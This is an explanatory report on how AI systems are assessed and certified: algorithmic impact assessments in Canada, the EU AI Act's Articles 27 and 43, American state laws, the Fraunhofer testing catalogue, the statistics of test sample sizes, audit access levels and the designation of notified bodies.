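One weak form doesn't show that the others are weak, but stakeholders raised similar concerns when the Government of Canada consulted on its third review of the directive in 2022. They asked for better assessments that were easier to find, stronger oversight, and an examination of whether the existing requirements worked. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, listed peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges. The government has since revised the directive and, in June 2025, added more detailed questions about algorithms and impacts to the questionnaire.

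Published assessments also don't give citizens a complete picture of the AI that the government uses. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials compiled the first version of a public AI register from the assessments, access to information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other records. The gaps in the assessments don't prove that departments broke the rules, since the directive doesn't cover AI that has no part in administrative decisions.

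It is harder to tell whether an assessment has ever stopped a system. Canadian departments complete one assessment at the design stage and another before launch, and must publish the final results. If the first assessment persuades a department to drop the project, there may never be final results to publish. The public record therefore over-represents systems that went ahead, and could understate the effect of the process. It could also overstate that effect, because departments may list safeguards they had already planned, as the Employment Insurance team may well have done with its manual checks.

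The effects of litigation are easier to see. Ljungholm (2026) examines the well-known cases of the Dutch SyRI system, which combined government data to flag people for possible benefit fraud, and a British tool that sorted visa applications by risk. A court in The Hague ruled against SyRI in 2020. The Home Office stopped using the visa tool the same year, after campaigners challenged it in court.

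### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

European law places a similar duty on some deployers. Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to public bodies, and to private organisations that provide public services, when they use a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except systems for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for their life or health insurance. The July 2026 amendment postponed this duty along with other high-risk obligations.

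A European agency using a benefits-eligibility tool would therefore have to do the assessment, but the supermarket would not, even though hiring is on the high-risk list. Ljungholm wants the EU to extend the duty to all high-risk commercial uses, which would include the supermarket's.

Before first using the system, the deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
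- the kinds of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

For similar cases, the deployer can reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but must update anything that goes out of date. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator responsible for checking AI systems on the market, by submitting a completed template. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, must supply the template. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment or the deployer to wait for a reply.

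Many of these deployers already have to do a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires one when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. If that assessment already covers part of what Article 27 requires, the new one only has to add the rest. An agency could reuse its account of the data and the security measures, then add how often it will use the tool, who will oversee it and how it might lead to wrongful refusals.

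The older duty is stricter in some ways. The organisation must assess whether its use of the data is necessary and proportionate, and should seek the views of the people concerned where appropriate. If it finds a high risk that it can't reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. Article 27 has no equivalent of that last step. The AI Act leaves data protection law in force, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. So the supermarket that Article 27 doesn't cover may still need a data protection impact assessment for its hiring tool.

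### Colorado and other American states

Colorado passed the first broad American law of this kind in May 2024. As passed, the Colorado AI Act required deployers to assess any high-risk system that plays a substantial part in decisions about things like jobs, loans, housing or health care. They had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. Each assessment had to cover the system's purpose and benefits, risk of discrimination, data, performance measures and monitoring after launch. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt. Deployers had to keep their assessments for at least three years and give them to the state attorney general on request, but they didn't have to publish them.

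Lawmakers began trying to rewrite the Act before it took effect, and in August 2025 they delayed its start from February to June 2026. The 2024 text shows what such a duty can contain, but it is not a reliable guide to what a company in Colorado must do in December 2026.

Other states have similar requirements in their privacy laws. Virginia, for example, requires companies to assess profiling that carries a foreseeable risk of unfair treatment, and its attorney general can ask to see the assessment. California's privacy agency completed rules in September 2025 that require many businesses to assess the risks of using automated technology for significant decisions about people. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026, and they must report to the agency from April 2028. Like Article 27, these laws let the regulator read an assessment but don't require anyone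 to wait for its opinion.

### Keeping the assessment from becoming paperwork

The obvious objection to all these schemes is that the organisation that wants to use a system also writes its assessment. Its staff know which answers will cause delay. They may also lack the time or expertise to find better ones, and repeating a paragraph six times looks more like haste than deceit. In both cases, the organisation can use the document as evidence that it considered people's rights, even if it didn't do so seriously.

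Publishing the assessments is the cheapest remedy. Outsiders can find contradictions in the Employment Insurance form only because Canada requires departments to publish them. A company in Colorado could have completed an equally weak form, and nobody outside the company would have seen it unless the attorney general asked for it. Publication works less well when the people affected don't know the form exists, and it doesn't by itself make the organisation respond.

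Asking affected people could improve the answers earlier. Benefit claimants know better than a project team what a month's delay does to a household. But the Canadian scoring gives departments little reason to ask them. Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and a department needs only 62 to get the full deduction, so it can get there without consulting anybody. The Employment Insurance team consulted five groups inside government and nobody outside.

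Outside review is the strongest remedy if the reviewers are independent and can examine the system as well as the form. Canada could extend peer review to a random sample of Level I systems at modest cost, which would make understating the risks less attractive. In Europe, much depends on the market surveillance authorities. Ljungholm argues that enforcement authorities lack the training and resources to verify how complex algorithms work, and wants them to have enough for "genuine technical audits". Without enough of both, authorities may do little more than file the notifications they receive.

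A certification body could do part of this work. It can check that the organisation completed the assessment before launch, that the right person approved it, and that somebody updated it after the last major change. It can ask for the evidence behind each factual answer. For the Employment Insurance model, that would mean finding out what the 90% measures, how many people lost money through wrongly closed claims, and how much. It could also report that two answers contradict each other.

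Suppose the evidence showed that one in fifty closed claims cost someone ten dollars a week. An auditor could confirm both numbers, and could object if the organisation had not followed its own rating scale. But whether this counts as "little to no impact" depends on how much ten dollars matters to someone out of work, and on whether faster service for everyone else justifies the loss. Auditors have no special expertise in that question, so they will usually have to accept a reasoned answer, as they do with the process clauses in standards.

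## How does an assessor test and inspect an AI system?

An assessor can find out how often a supermarket's hiring tool goes wrong, for whom, and whether the supermarket still runs the version that a laboratory tested. The assessor usually has to let others decide how much harm is acceptable. Fraunhofer IAIS had planned an inspection catalogue for early 2020 and published a method for these checks in July 2021. The English edition, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), covers systems that learn from data under six headings: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

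In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried out part of the catalogue on their emotion recognition system for RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam records a visitor's face during a film. The software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film's plot changes accordingly. The developers assessed their own system, so this was a first-party assessment and not certification in the ISO sense. Two of the three also work at Know Center, an Austrian research company that awards a seal under its own *Trustworthy AI Assessment Guideline* (2026).

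### From intended use to a measurable claim

The assessment begins with a short profile in which the developer describes the system's task, its inputs and outputs, how far people supervise it, whether it keeps learning in use, and where it should not be used. The developer also defines the "application domain", the inputs the system has to process correctly. For the hiring tool, these might be typed CVs in English or Polish from adults applying for jobs in the shop. A photo of a handwritten letter would fall outside the domain, so the tool should pass it to a recruiter instead of ranking it.

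The assessor next rates the damage that a failure could do under each of the six headings as low, medium or high. A system that predicts machine breakdowns would get a low rating for fairness, and the assessor could skip that heading. A system that decides on visas or loans would get a high rating. Reliability can never be rated low, because Poretschkin and colleagues reasoned that if errors did no damage, random outputs would serve just as well. Autischer and colleagues rated reliability and fairness as medium for the art installation. They also rated other headings as medium but lacked the time to assess them.

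The developer then turns each risk into a claim that a test can disprove, such as "If two CVs differ only in the name, the system ranks both or neither in the top fifty in at least 99% of cases." "Treats applicants fairly" is too vague to test.

Choosing the measure also means choosing an idea of fairness. Suppose the job requires a forklift licence, and 40 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants have one. A tool that makes no mistakes will shortlist 40% of the men and 20% of the women. To shortlist equal shares of men and women, it would have to reject men who have the licence or accept women who don't. Poretschkin and colleagues list equal shares and equal accuracy as possible definitions of fairness between groups, and expect the developer to justify the choice.

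They set no general pass marks either, because the right mark depends on the use. For machine translation, they repeat an example from DIN and DKE, which recommended a BLEU score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. In other cases, the developer proposes a target and argues for it. Relying on the developer's proposal has the same drawback as the process clauses in EN 18286.

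### Why reading the file is not enough

The developer backs up each claim with documents, test reports or descriptions of processes. These cover the data, the model, the software around it and its operation. An assessor can simply check whether this file is complete and plausible. But Poretschkin and colleagues note that independent tests give more assurance, and the art installation shows why.

The original software, EmoPy, was no longer in development, so Autischer and colleagues rebuilt it. Their copy classified 54% of the validation photographs correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four possible answers. The older documentation had concentrated on accuracy, which made the system look usable. But the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, was only about 27%, barely above the minimum of 25% for four answers. Its entropy, which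 measures how evenly it spread probability over the answers, was 1.38, close to the maximum of 1.39.

The datasets also had no information on age, gender or ethnicity, so the team estimated these characteristics with FairFace, another piece of software, to compare accuracy between groups. They found that the photographs were mostly of white people and of people in the middle age groups. The fairness results below depend on the accuracy of FairFace's estimates.

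The team added a third dataset and enlarged the model from about 1,700 adjustable values to more than 300,000. The new version gave these results:

| Test photographs | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| All | 68.19% |
| Female faces | 69.78% |
| Male faces | 66.22% |
| Caucasian | nearly 70% |
| Asian | 67% |
| African-American | 62% |
| Aged 70 or over | 45.61% |
| Blurred images | 54.89% |

The overall result beat the team's minimum of 60%, and confidence rose to 78.7%, which the team counted as an improvement. But if 78.7% is the average over the same photographs, the new model's confidence is about ten percentage points higher than its accuracy, whereas the old model's confidence was lower than its accuracy. Poretschkin and colleagues treat an unrealistic estimate of uncertainty as a separate risk, so the new figure also needed checking against accuracy.

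The photographs came from research datasets, not from the installation. The team altered them to simulate bad light, headscarves and caps. This is a sensible start, but it can't show how well the software reads a visitor who is watching a film in a darkened room.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Percentages like these also depend on the number of cases tested. For example, a simpler requirement for the hiring tool might be that it never overlooks a food hygiene certificate listed on a CV, because the job requires one. A laboratory tests the tool on 300 CVs that list the certificate, and it finds every one.

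The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the tool misses a share *p* of certificates, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)^300. At a failure rate of 0.1% that chance is 74%, so a clean record would be unremarkable. At 1% it is only about 5%. Statisticians commonly use this 5% level to set a "95% upper bound", which here is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If the tool passes all 300 tests, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of certificates. Dividing three by the number of passed tests gives nearly the same answer. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

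Suppose 15 of the 300 CVs were in Polish. The tool got all of them right, but for Polish CVs alone the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%. The tool could fail on one in ten Polish CVs and still get all 15 right. To support the 1% claim for Polish CVs, the laboratory would need to test 299 of them without a failure. Covering twenty groups this way would take about 6,000 CVs, and combinations such as older Polish-speaking women would need still more.

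Testing a claim of equal treatment takes more data because it compares two uncertain numbers. If about 20% of men and 20% of women reach the shortlist, the laboratory needs roughly 490 applicants of each sex to measure the gap to within five percentage points. Measuring it to within one point would take about 12,300 of each. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. Even if no real differences exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty independent comparisons at the 5% level will show a "significant" difference. An assessor should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results.

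In their text, Autischer and colleagues gave percentages for each group without the number of faces. The smallest group that could produce the 45.61% reported for people over 70 is 57 people, with 26 classified correctly. If the group was that small, the 95% interval runs from about 33% to 58%, which is entirely below the 60% minimum that the team set for the whole system. Without group sizes, nobody can tell whether the gap of almost eight points between white and African-American faces is a stable property of the model or partly chance.

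Rare harms are even harder to test for, because it takes about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 cases. At that rate, a tool that reads 100,000 CVs a year could still miss ten certificates. Where each test is expensive or dangerous, as with pedestrians and self-driving cars, assessors can't rely on counting failures alone. They can concentrate on the hardest situations, or check that a second safeguard catches the failure. Tests of hard cases are good for finding out how a system fails, but they don't show how often it will fail in ordinary use.

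### When test cases do not resemble use

These calculations assume that the test cases are independent and have the same mix as real use. If the tool misses no certificates in English CVs and 10% of those in Polish ones, there is about a one-in-five chance that all 15 Polish CVs in the laboratory will pass. The laboratory would then report an upper bound of 1%, but in the small town where half the applicants write in Polish, the tool would miss 5% of all certificates. The 1% figure applies only to a place where one applicant in twenty writes in Polish, and more tests with the same mix would not make it true for the town.

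Samples can also fail to be independent. Autischer and colleagues expanded 23,630 photographs to 259,930, an average of eleven versions of each, by adding copies with changes such as blur, rotation or simulated head coverings. These copies are useful for training and for checking robustness, but eleven versions of one face represent the public much less well than eleven different faces would.

Test cases can also leak into the training data. Developers normally evaluate a model on data they kept out of training, as *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) describes. The paper came from a workshop that Germany's federal IT security office organised with partners. If the maker trained the hiring tool on the 300 test CVs, or near copies of them, the tool may get a perfect score only because it has memorised them. The problem is worse for language models because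 developers train them on vast amounts of web text, which can include published tests and their answers.

Even without any copying, the maker gradually fits the tool to the same 300 CVs if it runs them after every change and keeps whichever version scores best. An assessor can guard against this by writing new cases, keeping them secret and no longer using them once the maker has seen them. Secrecy is difficult when the tool runs on the maker's own servers, because the maker can see every query.

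### What access to the system can show

What an assessor can conclude also depends on how much of the system the maker opens up.

| Access | What the assessor could learn about the hiring tool | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | How often it misses certificates, and whether changing a name changes the ranking | Why this happens, and whether the test CVs were in the training data |
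| The model's internals | Which parts of a CV affect the ranking most, and which small changes cause errors | What the maker knew, and how recruiters use the ranking |
| Training data and company records | How many Polish CVs the maker used, and what its own tests and complaints revealed | Whether the released tool behaves as the records suggest |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should at minimum include querying the system, or "black-box access". Querying produces evidence about the system itself, and an assessor can easily repeat it, while documents may describe the system the maker meant to build rather than the one it built. But the evidence is only good if the assessor queries the same version, with the same settings, that customers receive.

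*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that querying a system is not enough for a rigorous audit. With access to the model's internals, auditors can carry out stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly, and retrain it slightly to see how its behaviour changes. With the company's records, they can also examine how the company developed the system and aim their tests at likely weak points.

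An assessor who can only send queries to the hiring tool might find two failures in 15 Polish CVs and not know whether they were due to chance. If the maker's records showed that only 200 of its 500,000 training CVs were in Polish, chance would seem a much less likely explanation. The assessor would then have good reason to test other languages that are rare in the data.

An assessor who can see a system's internals may still not understand them. In 2022, Berghoff and colleagues roughly estimated how well auditors could examine different aspects of AI. They gave the best scores to traceability and risk management, where auditors could adapt older methods. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most work. They based the scores mainly on experience and intuition, but the scores help explain why so much early AI auditing concentrated on paperwork.

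### Inspecting parts that work separately but fail together

A laboratory may test a model alone, but the supermarket uses a product with many parts. One company's software might extract dates from the CVs and pass them to another company's ranking model. An applicant who worked from 1 February to 1 November 2025 appears as "01/02/2025 to 01/11/2025". Even if both parts pass their own tests, the ranking model could read the month first and count nine days of experience instead of nine months.

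An inspector can catch this by following real CVs from upload to the recruiter's screen. The inspector would also check which model version is running, what the system does with a CV it can't read, and whether recruiters notice and correct errors. At the art installation, the inspector would watch what happens when two visitors stand in front of the camera, or when one is wearing glasses.

Assessment is also harder when the maker of a hiring tool rents its language model from a supplier. The supplier can change the model, and the old test results may then no longer apply. It can also withdraw the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites the case of Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. The maker may also be unable to show an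 assessor the supplier's training data, because it doesn't have the data or the right to share it.

In an August 2026 paper, Davis and colleagues reviewed the literature on auditing whole systems instead of models alone. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they kept 58 that dealt with audits of how components, surroundings or several AI systems work together.

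They compared these 58 documents with audits in aviation, where independent auditors follow an established standard and test the whole system for system-level faults. Two thirds of the AI documents proposed or discussed a method without applying an existing one. Together, the 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches, meant to assess 33 qualities. Nearly 75% relied on internal auditing. Fewer than 5%, at most two documents, cited an established standard or certification. Some didn't really test the system. One study claimed to audit software for recognising skin cancer but measured only the model's performance.

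The 5% figure describes academic research better than it describes the work of certification bodies. Davis and colleagues excluded the ISO and IEEE standards themselves, and academic databases contain few commercial audit reports. Their search also predates ISO/IEC 42005 and EN 18286. Even so, this literature offers assessors few proven methods for checking how the parts of an AI product work together.

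### Recording faults and reaching a decision

When the evidence falls short of a requirement, the assessor records a nonconformity, ideally naming the requirement the system missed and explaining how anyone can reproduce the problem. For example, "Missed the hygiene certificate in 4 of 30 Polish CVs, against a limit of 1%" is more useful to the maker than "Unfair to Polish speakers" because it describes a specific failure that can be acted on and tested again.

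An AI system can pass the Fraunhofer assessment despite nonconformities, which the catalogue calls "discrepancies". The assessor collects the discrepancies under each heading and rates the remaining risks as negligible, acceptable or unacceptable. The last step is to weigh the risks under different headings against each other, because reducing one can increase another. For example, publishing more about how a system works may help attackers. Poretschkin and colleagues allow gaps that are within reasonable limits if the developer can plausibly show that such trade-offs make them unavoidable. This is realistic, but it leaves the assessor a lot of discretion in the last step.

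Autischer and colleagues concluded that the art installation's system met the criteria for reliability and fairness and that the gaps were "within acceptable bounds across all tested categories". Yet accuracy for people over 70 was more than 22 points lower than for younger people. The team could not find more photographs of older faces and noted that older people were not the installation's main audience. It added that certifying the system for other uses would require fixing the problem first.

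This is defensible for an art film, since a wrong guess leads to little more than an odd turn in the plot. An independent assessor might still have recorded a nonconformity and limited the approval to visitors under 70. ISO/IEC 17065 also requires the certification body to give the final decision to someone who took no part in the evaluation. In a self-certification, the same people can build the system, set the pass mark, run the tests and accept the exceptions.

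The exercise showed that the catalogue is useful during development. By working through it, the team found the low confidence and the missing demographic data, and fixed much of what it found. The results don't cover the four headings the team left out. They also don't establish legal compliance, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and completing it does not replace the assessment the AI Act requires.

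### Watching for changes

An unchanged model's test results go out of date as the world changes, a problem engineers call *drift*. If the supermarket opens a warehouse, for instance, it will start receiving CVs from drivers and mechanics that are unlike any in the tests. Results also go out of date when the maker retrains the model, because fixing one fault can introduce another.

Poretschkin and colleagues therefore include a risk area for changes over time under most of their headings. A system can pass before launch if its planned monitoring is adequate. An assessment during operation should also check that the monitoring happens and works.

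How well monitoring works depends on the sample size and the threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a recruiter reads 50 CVs a month that list a hygiene certificate and raises the alarm if the tool has missed the certificate in at least three. If the tool normally misses 1%, the recruiter will raise a false alarm about once every six years. If the rate jumps to 5%, the recruiter has slightly less than an even chance of raising the alarm each month, so the fault will probably last for a couple of months. With a larger sample, the recruiter would find the fault sooner but spend more time checking.

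An AI system that keeps learning after sale may differ from the assessed version within a day. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* describes a guideline from notified bodies, the certification bodies that EU states designate to carry out legally required assessments. These bodies considered self-learning medical systems difficult to certify unless the maker supplied suitable safety tests. Ordinary AI devices also need continuing attention. A speaker quoted by RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, described assessments as "no longer one-time certifications".

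### When the assessors use AI too

Continuous checking creates more work for assessors, and some are turning to AI for help. At a RAPS conference in Lisbon in May 2026, speakers described how notified bodies for medical devices are doing this. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Euro Convergence* that TÜV SÜD has an internal system for analysing documents. It checks whether a manufacturer's file is complete, compares passages for consistency, and looks for references to the wrong standards. TÜV SÜD developed it with data from manufacturers who volunteered. GMED, a competitor, built its online application portal first and is now working out where to add AI. It is discussing ways to analyse manufacturers' data without moving them out of the manufacturers' own systems, partly because of cybersecurity concerns.

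These are fairly modest uses. Notified bodies have backlogs and long technical files to review, so a tool that finds a missing annex in seconds can give a specialist more time for harder questions. The lawyer Erik Vollebregt told the conference that he could tell when auditors had started using AI because their questions became "more polished and also more prolific". More questions mean more work for manufacturers and don't necessarily lead to a better assessment.

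The main worry is error. Officials and notified bodies warned at the 2025 conference that AI was still prone to mistakes and needed human review (Al-Faruque, 2025). The trade magazine Quality Digest describes language models that invent clause numbers or attribute a requirement to the wrong standard. An invented clause could lead an assessor to record a nonconformity against a rule that doesn't exist. Missing a real problem is worse, because nobody may have a reason to look again.

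The speakers in Lisbon agreed that people must make the decisions. Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD said assessors should base their decisions on the documents themselves, not on a model's summary. Tom Patten of GMED saw a conflict between convenience and doing the work responsibly. This conflict is a serious problem for human review, since a tired assessor who has seen the software check a hundred files correctly may stop reading the next one closely. If a manufacturer drafts its file with one language model and the notified body checks it with a similar one, both models may miss the same mistake.

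Assessors could test their own tools the way they test other people's. A notified body could plant 300 known errors in old files and count how many its software finds. If the software finds them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%, provided the planted errors resemble the ones manufacturers make.

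## Which AI systems must be assessed before sale in the EU, and by whom?

Article 43 of the EU's AI Act leaves the assessment of most stand-alone high-risk systems to their providers. From December 2027, for example, the maker of a new hiring tool will have to assess it before selling it in the EU, but nobody outside the company will have to check the result. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for certain biometric systems and for AI in products that already needed it, such as medical devices.

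### The path through Article 43

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU product law requires third-party assessment. Or it can have one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, marking exams, scoring credit or examining asylum applications. The text of the amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduced it, then leads the provider through three steps:

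1. If one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I covers the system, the provider follows the procedure in that law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. These laws deal with medical devices, lifts and toys, among other things. They take priority even if the system's use also appears in Annex III.
2. If the system identifies people remotely, recognises emotions or sorts people by sensitive characteristics, the provider needs a notified body and follows Annex VII. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, can choose to assess the system itself instead.
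3. For every other use in Annex III, the provider assesses the system itself under Annex VI. The Act calls this "internal control".

The hiring tool reaches the third step. Under Annex VI, its maker checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, and can use EN 18286 to do so. It then examines the technical documentation to check that the tool meets the Act's essential requirements. Finally, it checks that the tool's development process and post-sale monitoring plan match that documentation.

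The file must contain signed and dated test reports, an explanation of why the chosen performance measures are appropriate, and the tool's accuracy for particular groups it is meant to be used on. A maker that sells to the town where half the applicants write in Polish should therefore be able to report the tool's accuracy for Polish speakers. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the result, attaches the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. When a notified body takes part in an assessment, its number follows the CE marking, so a buyer who sees no number can tell that the maker did the assessment alone.

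A provider can also conclude that a listed system isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for example when it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons and register the system, although the European Parliament and Council shortened the registration entry in July 2026. The hiring tool almost certainly doesn't qualify for this exception, which excludes systems that profile people.

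For the second step, suppose a football club scans the faces of everyone entering its stadium and compares them with photographs of banned fans, in a country whose law allows this. Annex III covers this system because it performs remote biometric identification. Annex III excludes a gate that only verifies a season-ticket holder's identity by comparing their face with the one photograph on their account.

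In December 2026, the provider of the stadium system could not have assessed it without a notified body. Self-assessment depends on harmonised standards for accuracy, data and the other essential requirements, and the only harmonised standard with legal effect was EN 18286, which covers quality management. If the missing standards arrive and the provider applies them in full, it can assess the system itself. The delay therefore means more outside assessment of biometric systems, and finishing the standards will probably mean less. The same rule applies to emotion recognition, so if somebody put the art installation's software on the market while the standards were missing, its developers' self-certification would not be enough.

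If the police or an immigration authority will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The July amendment also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for required third-party assessments of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems that form part of a very large online platform. The Commission must give the work to a notified body, and the provider pays.

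The third example is software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. EU law treats it as a medical device and requires a notified body to assess it, which also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. The notified body checks the software against both laws in one procedure. A simple health app that its maker may assess alone under device law does not become high-risk in this way.

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards for the whole product. A manufacturer whose product includes high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's essential requirements.

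### What a notified body can demand

Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another. Notified bodies must tell each other about the applications they refuse. These rules make it harder for a provider to try one body after another, but it can still start with the one it expects to be most lenient.

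The notified body first assesses the quality management system, then the technical documentation. It can see the training, validation and test data where relevant and necessary. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. Annex VII lets it examine the trained model, including its parameters, only if every other reasonable means has failed and it gives reasons for the request. Casper and colleagues, however, argued that rigorous audits need access to a model's internals.

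A certificate can therefore rest entirely on the maker's own tests if the notified body finds them convincing. Suppose the maker of the stadium system reports fewer than one false match per 10,000 faces. At one per 10,000, a crowd of 40,000 would produce four false matches per game. The body would again need about 30,000 tests without a false match to confirm such a low rate independently, so it has an obvious reason to examine the maker's test instead. A useful examination would include checking who was tested, since a low average could hide a much higher rate for one ethnic group.

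If the system fails, the notified body must give detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. If the system passes, the body carries out periodic audits, may visit the places where the provider develops and tests the system, and may run more tests.

Certificates last up to four years for systems in Annex III and up to five for AI in products. Renewal requires a reassessment. The notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't fix the problem, and the provider can appeal. A provider that assesses its own hiring tool receives no certificate, so there is no expiry date that requires it to reassess the tool.

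### When a change requires a new assessment

A certificate can last four years, during which the maker may update its software every month. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the essential requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

The hiring tool needs a new assessment if its maker replaces the language model inside it without having planned to, and the tool's accuracy changes enough to affect compliance. It also needs one if the maker starts offering it for choosing which employees to dismiss, because that is a new purpose. Correcting a spelling mistake on the recruiter's screen is not a substantial modification, so it does not require a new assessment.

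If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The provider could, for instance, describe a monthly retraining procedure, the tests that each new version must pass, and the limits within which its accuracy may move. A vague description would let the provider change almost anything, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how strictly the assessor reads the plan.

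Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under Annex VI, the provider alone decides whether a new assessment is needed, even if it would prefer to avoid one.

### How a certification body becomes a notified body

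Before a certification body can start this work, an authority must verify it and then officially tell the Commission and the other member states about its designation, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Notification*. This authority, which the Act calls the notifying authority, may leave the technical assessment to the national accreditation body.

The applicant must show that it is independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It must not design or sell high-risk AI, or offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It also needs liability insurance and permanent access to staff who understand the relevant types of AI, their data and the Act's requirements. The staffing requirement may be the hardest to meet, since AI companies want to hire the same people.

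After the notifying authority reports a designation, the Commission and other member states have two weeks to object if the body has an accreditation certificate, or two months if it has proved its competence another way. The notifying authority then monitors the body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. If a state fails to act against an incompetent body, the Commission can act instead.

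After a withdrawal, certificates that the body issued properly can remain valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. This protects the body's customers from its mistakes, but they may struggle to find another body with time to take over if there are few.

### What changed in July 2026

The original Act would have applied its high-risk requirements to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products a year later. The European Parliament and Council moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. In the recitals to the amendment, they blamed late standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. They concluded that keeping the first date would have raised compliance costs unjustifiably. The new dates will apply even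 if the remaining standards are late again.

Systems first sold before the deadline don't have to be assessed under the Act unless the maker significantly changes their design. If the maker lawfully sells the first copy of its hiring tool in November 2027, for example, it can keep selling the same version after the deadline without an assessment. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The exemption is probably less valuable for software than for machines, because software that never changes soon becomes hard to sell, but it gives makers a reason to release products before the deadline.

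The amendment also tried to speed up designation. A body that already works under a product law can submit a single application and go through one assessment for both that law and the AI Act, if the product law provides for this. One designation under the AI Act then covers all the product laws in Section A under which the body works.

A new list of codes defines what each notified body may assess. One set of codes identifies the product or biometric use, and another identifies the technology. A notified body for the skin cancer software would need the code for medical devices and the code for AI that processes images and video. Hiring, credit scoring and asylum have no codes because no notified body has to assess those systems.

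Bodies already designated to assess products can also assess high-risk AI before they are designated under the Act, if their independence and competence in AI were checked for their earlier designation. They must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028. According to the recitals, this temporary power lasts 18 months, so it would end about six months before the requirements for medical devices begin. The binding text sets only the application deadline, so it is unclear what a body may do while it waits for a decision.

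### Will there be enough notified bodies?

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. A week before the deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found most of them behind schedule. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, by 17 June 2026 nine states had designated both authorities, and another twelve had made partial progress, such as a pending bill or one appointment. Six had designated neither. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* warned that the Commission could open infringement proceedings against states that named no market surveillance authority.

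A certification body has to apply in the state where it is established, so a body that is otherwise ready can be delayed if that state has no notifying authority. The European Commission must keep a public list of designated bodies, as its *Article 35* sets out, but it may contain few or no medical device specialists until well into 2027. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned before the amendment became law that designation could start only after further EU and national measures, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and assess the devices.

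Team-NB expected bottlenecks, differences between countries and, if nothing changed, "a failed implementation". Its *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) had already welcomed a coordinated approach to designation because the schedule was tight, and Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, had reported the association's warning that a shortage of reviewers could "massively hinder" the Act. Team-NB's members would benefit from an easier path to designation, so it has an interest in giving this warning. But a commentator, Gilbert, made a similar point to Medical Device Network, arguing that the obstacle was the designation of notified bodies more than a lack of them.

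There is also a precedent in medical devices, where stricter EU rules took effect in 2021. The European Commission later named limited capacity at notified bodies as one reason why important devices risked disappearing from the market. Lawmakers extended the transition for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class, so many of the same bodies will be finishing that work as requests for AI assessments arrive. According to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026), these bodies also face new rules on quotations and deadlines for contracts signed from 25 February 2027, and are unsure whether they have the staff to comply.

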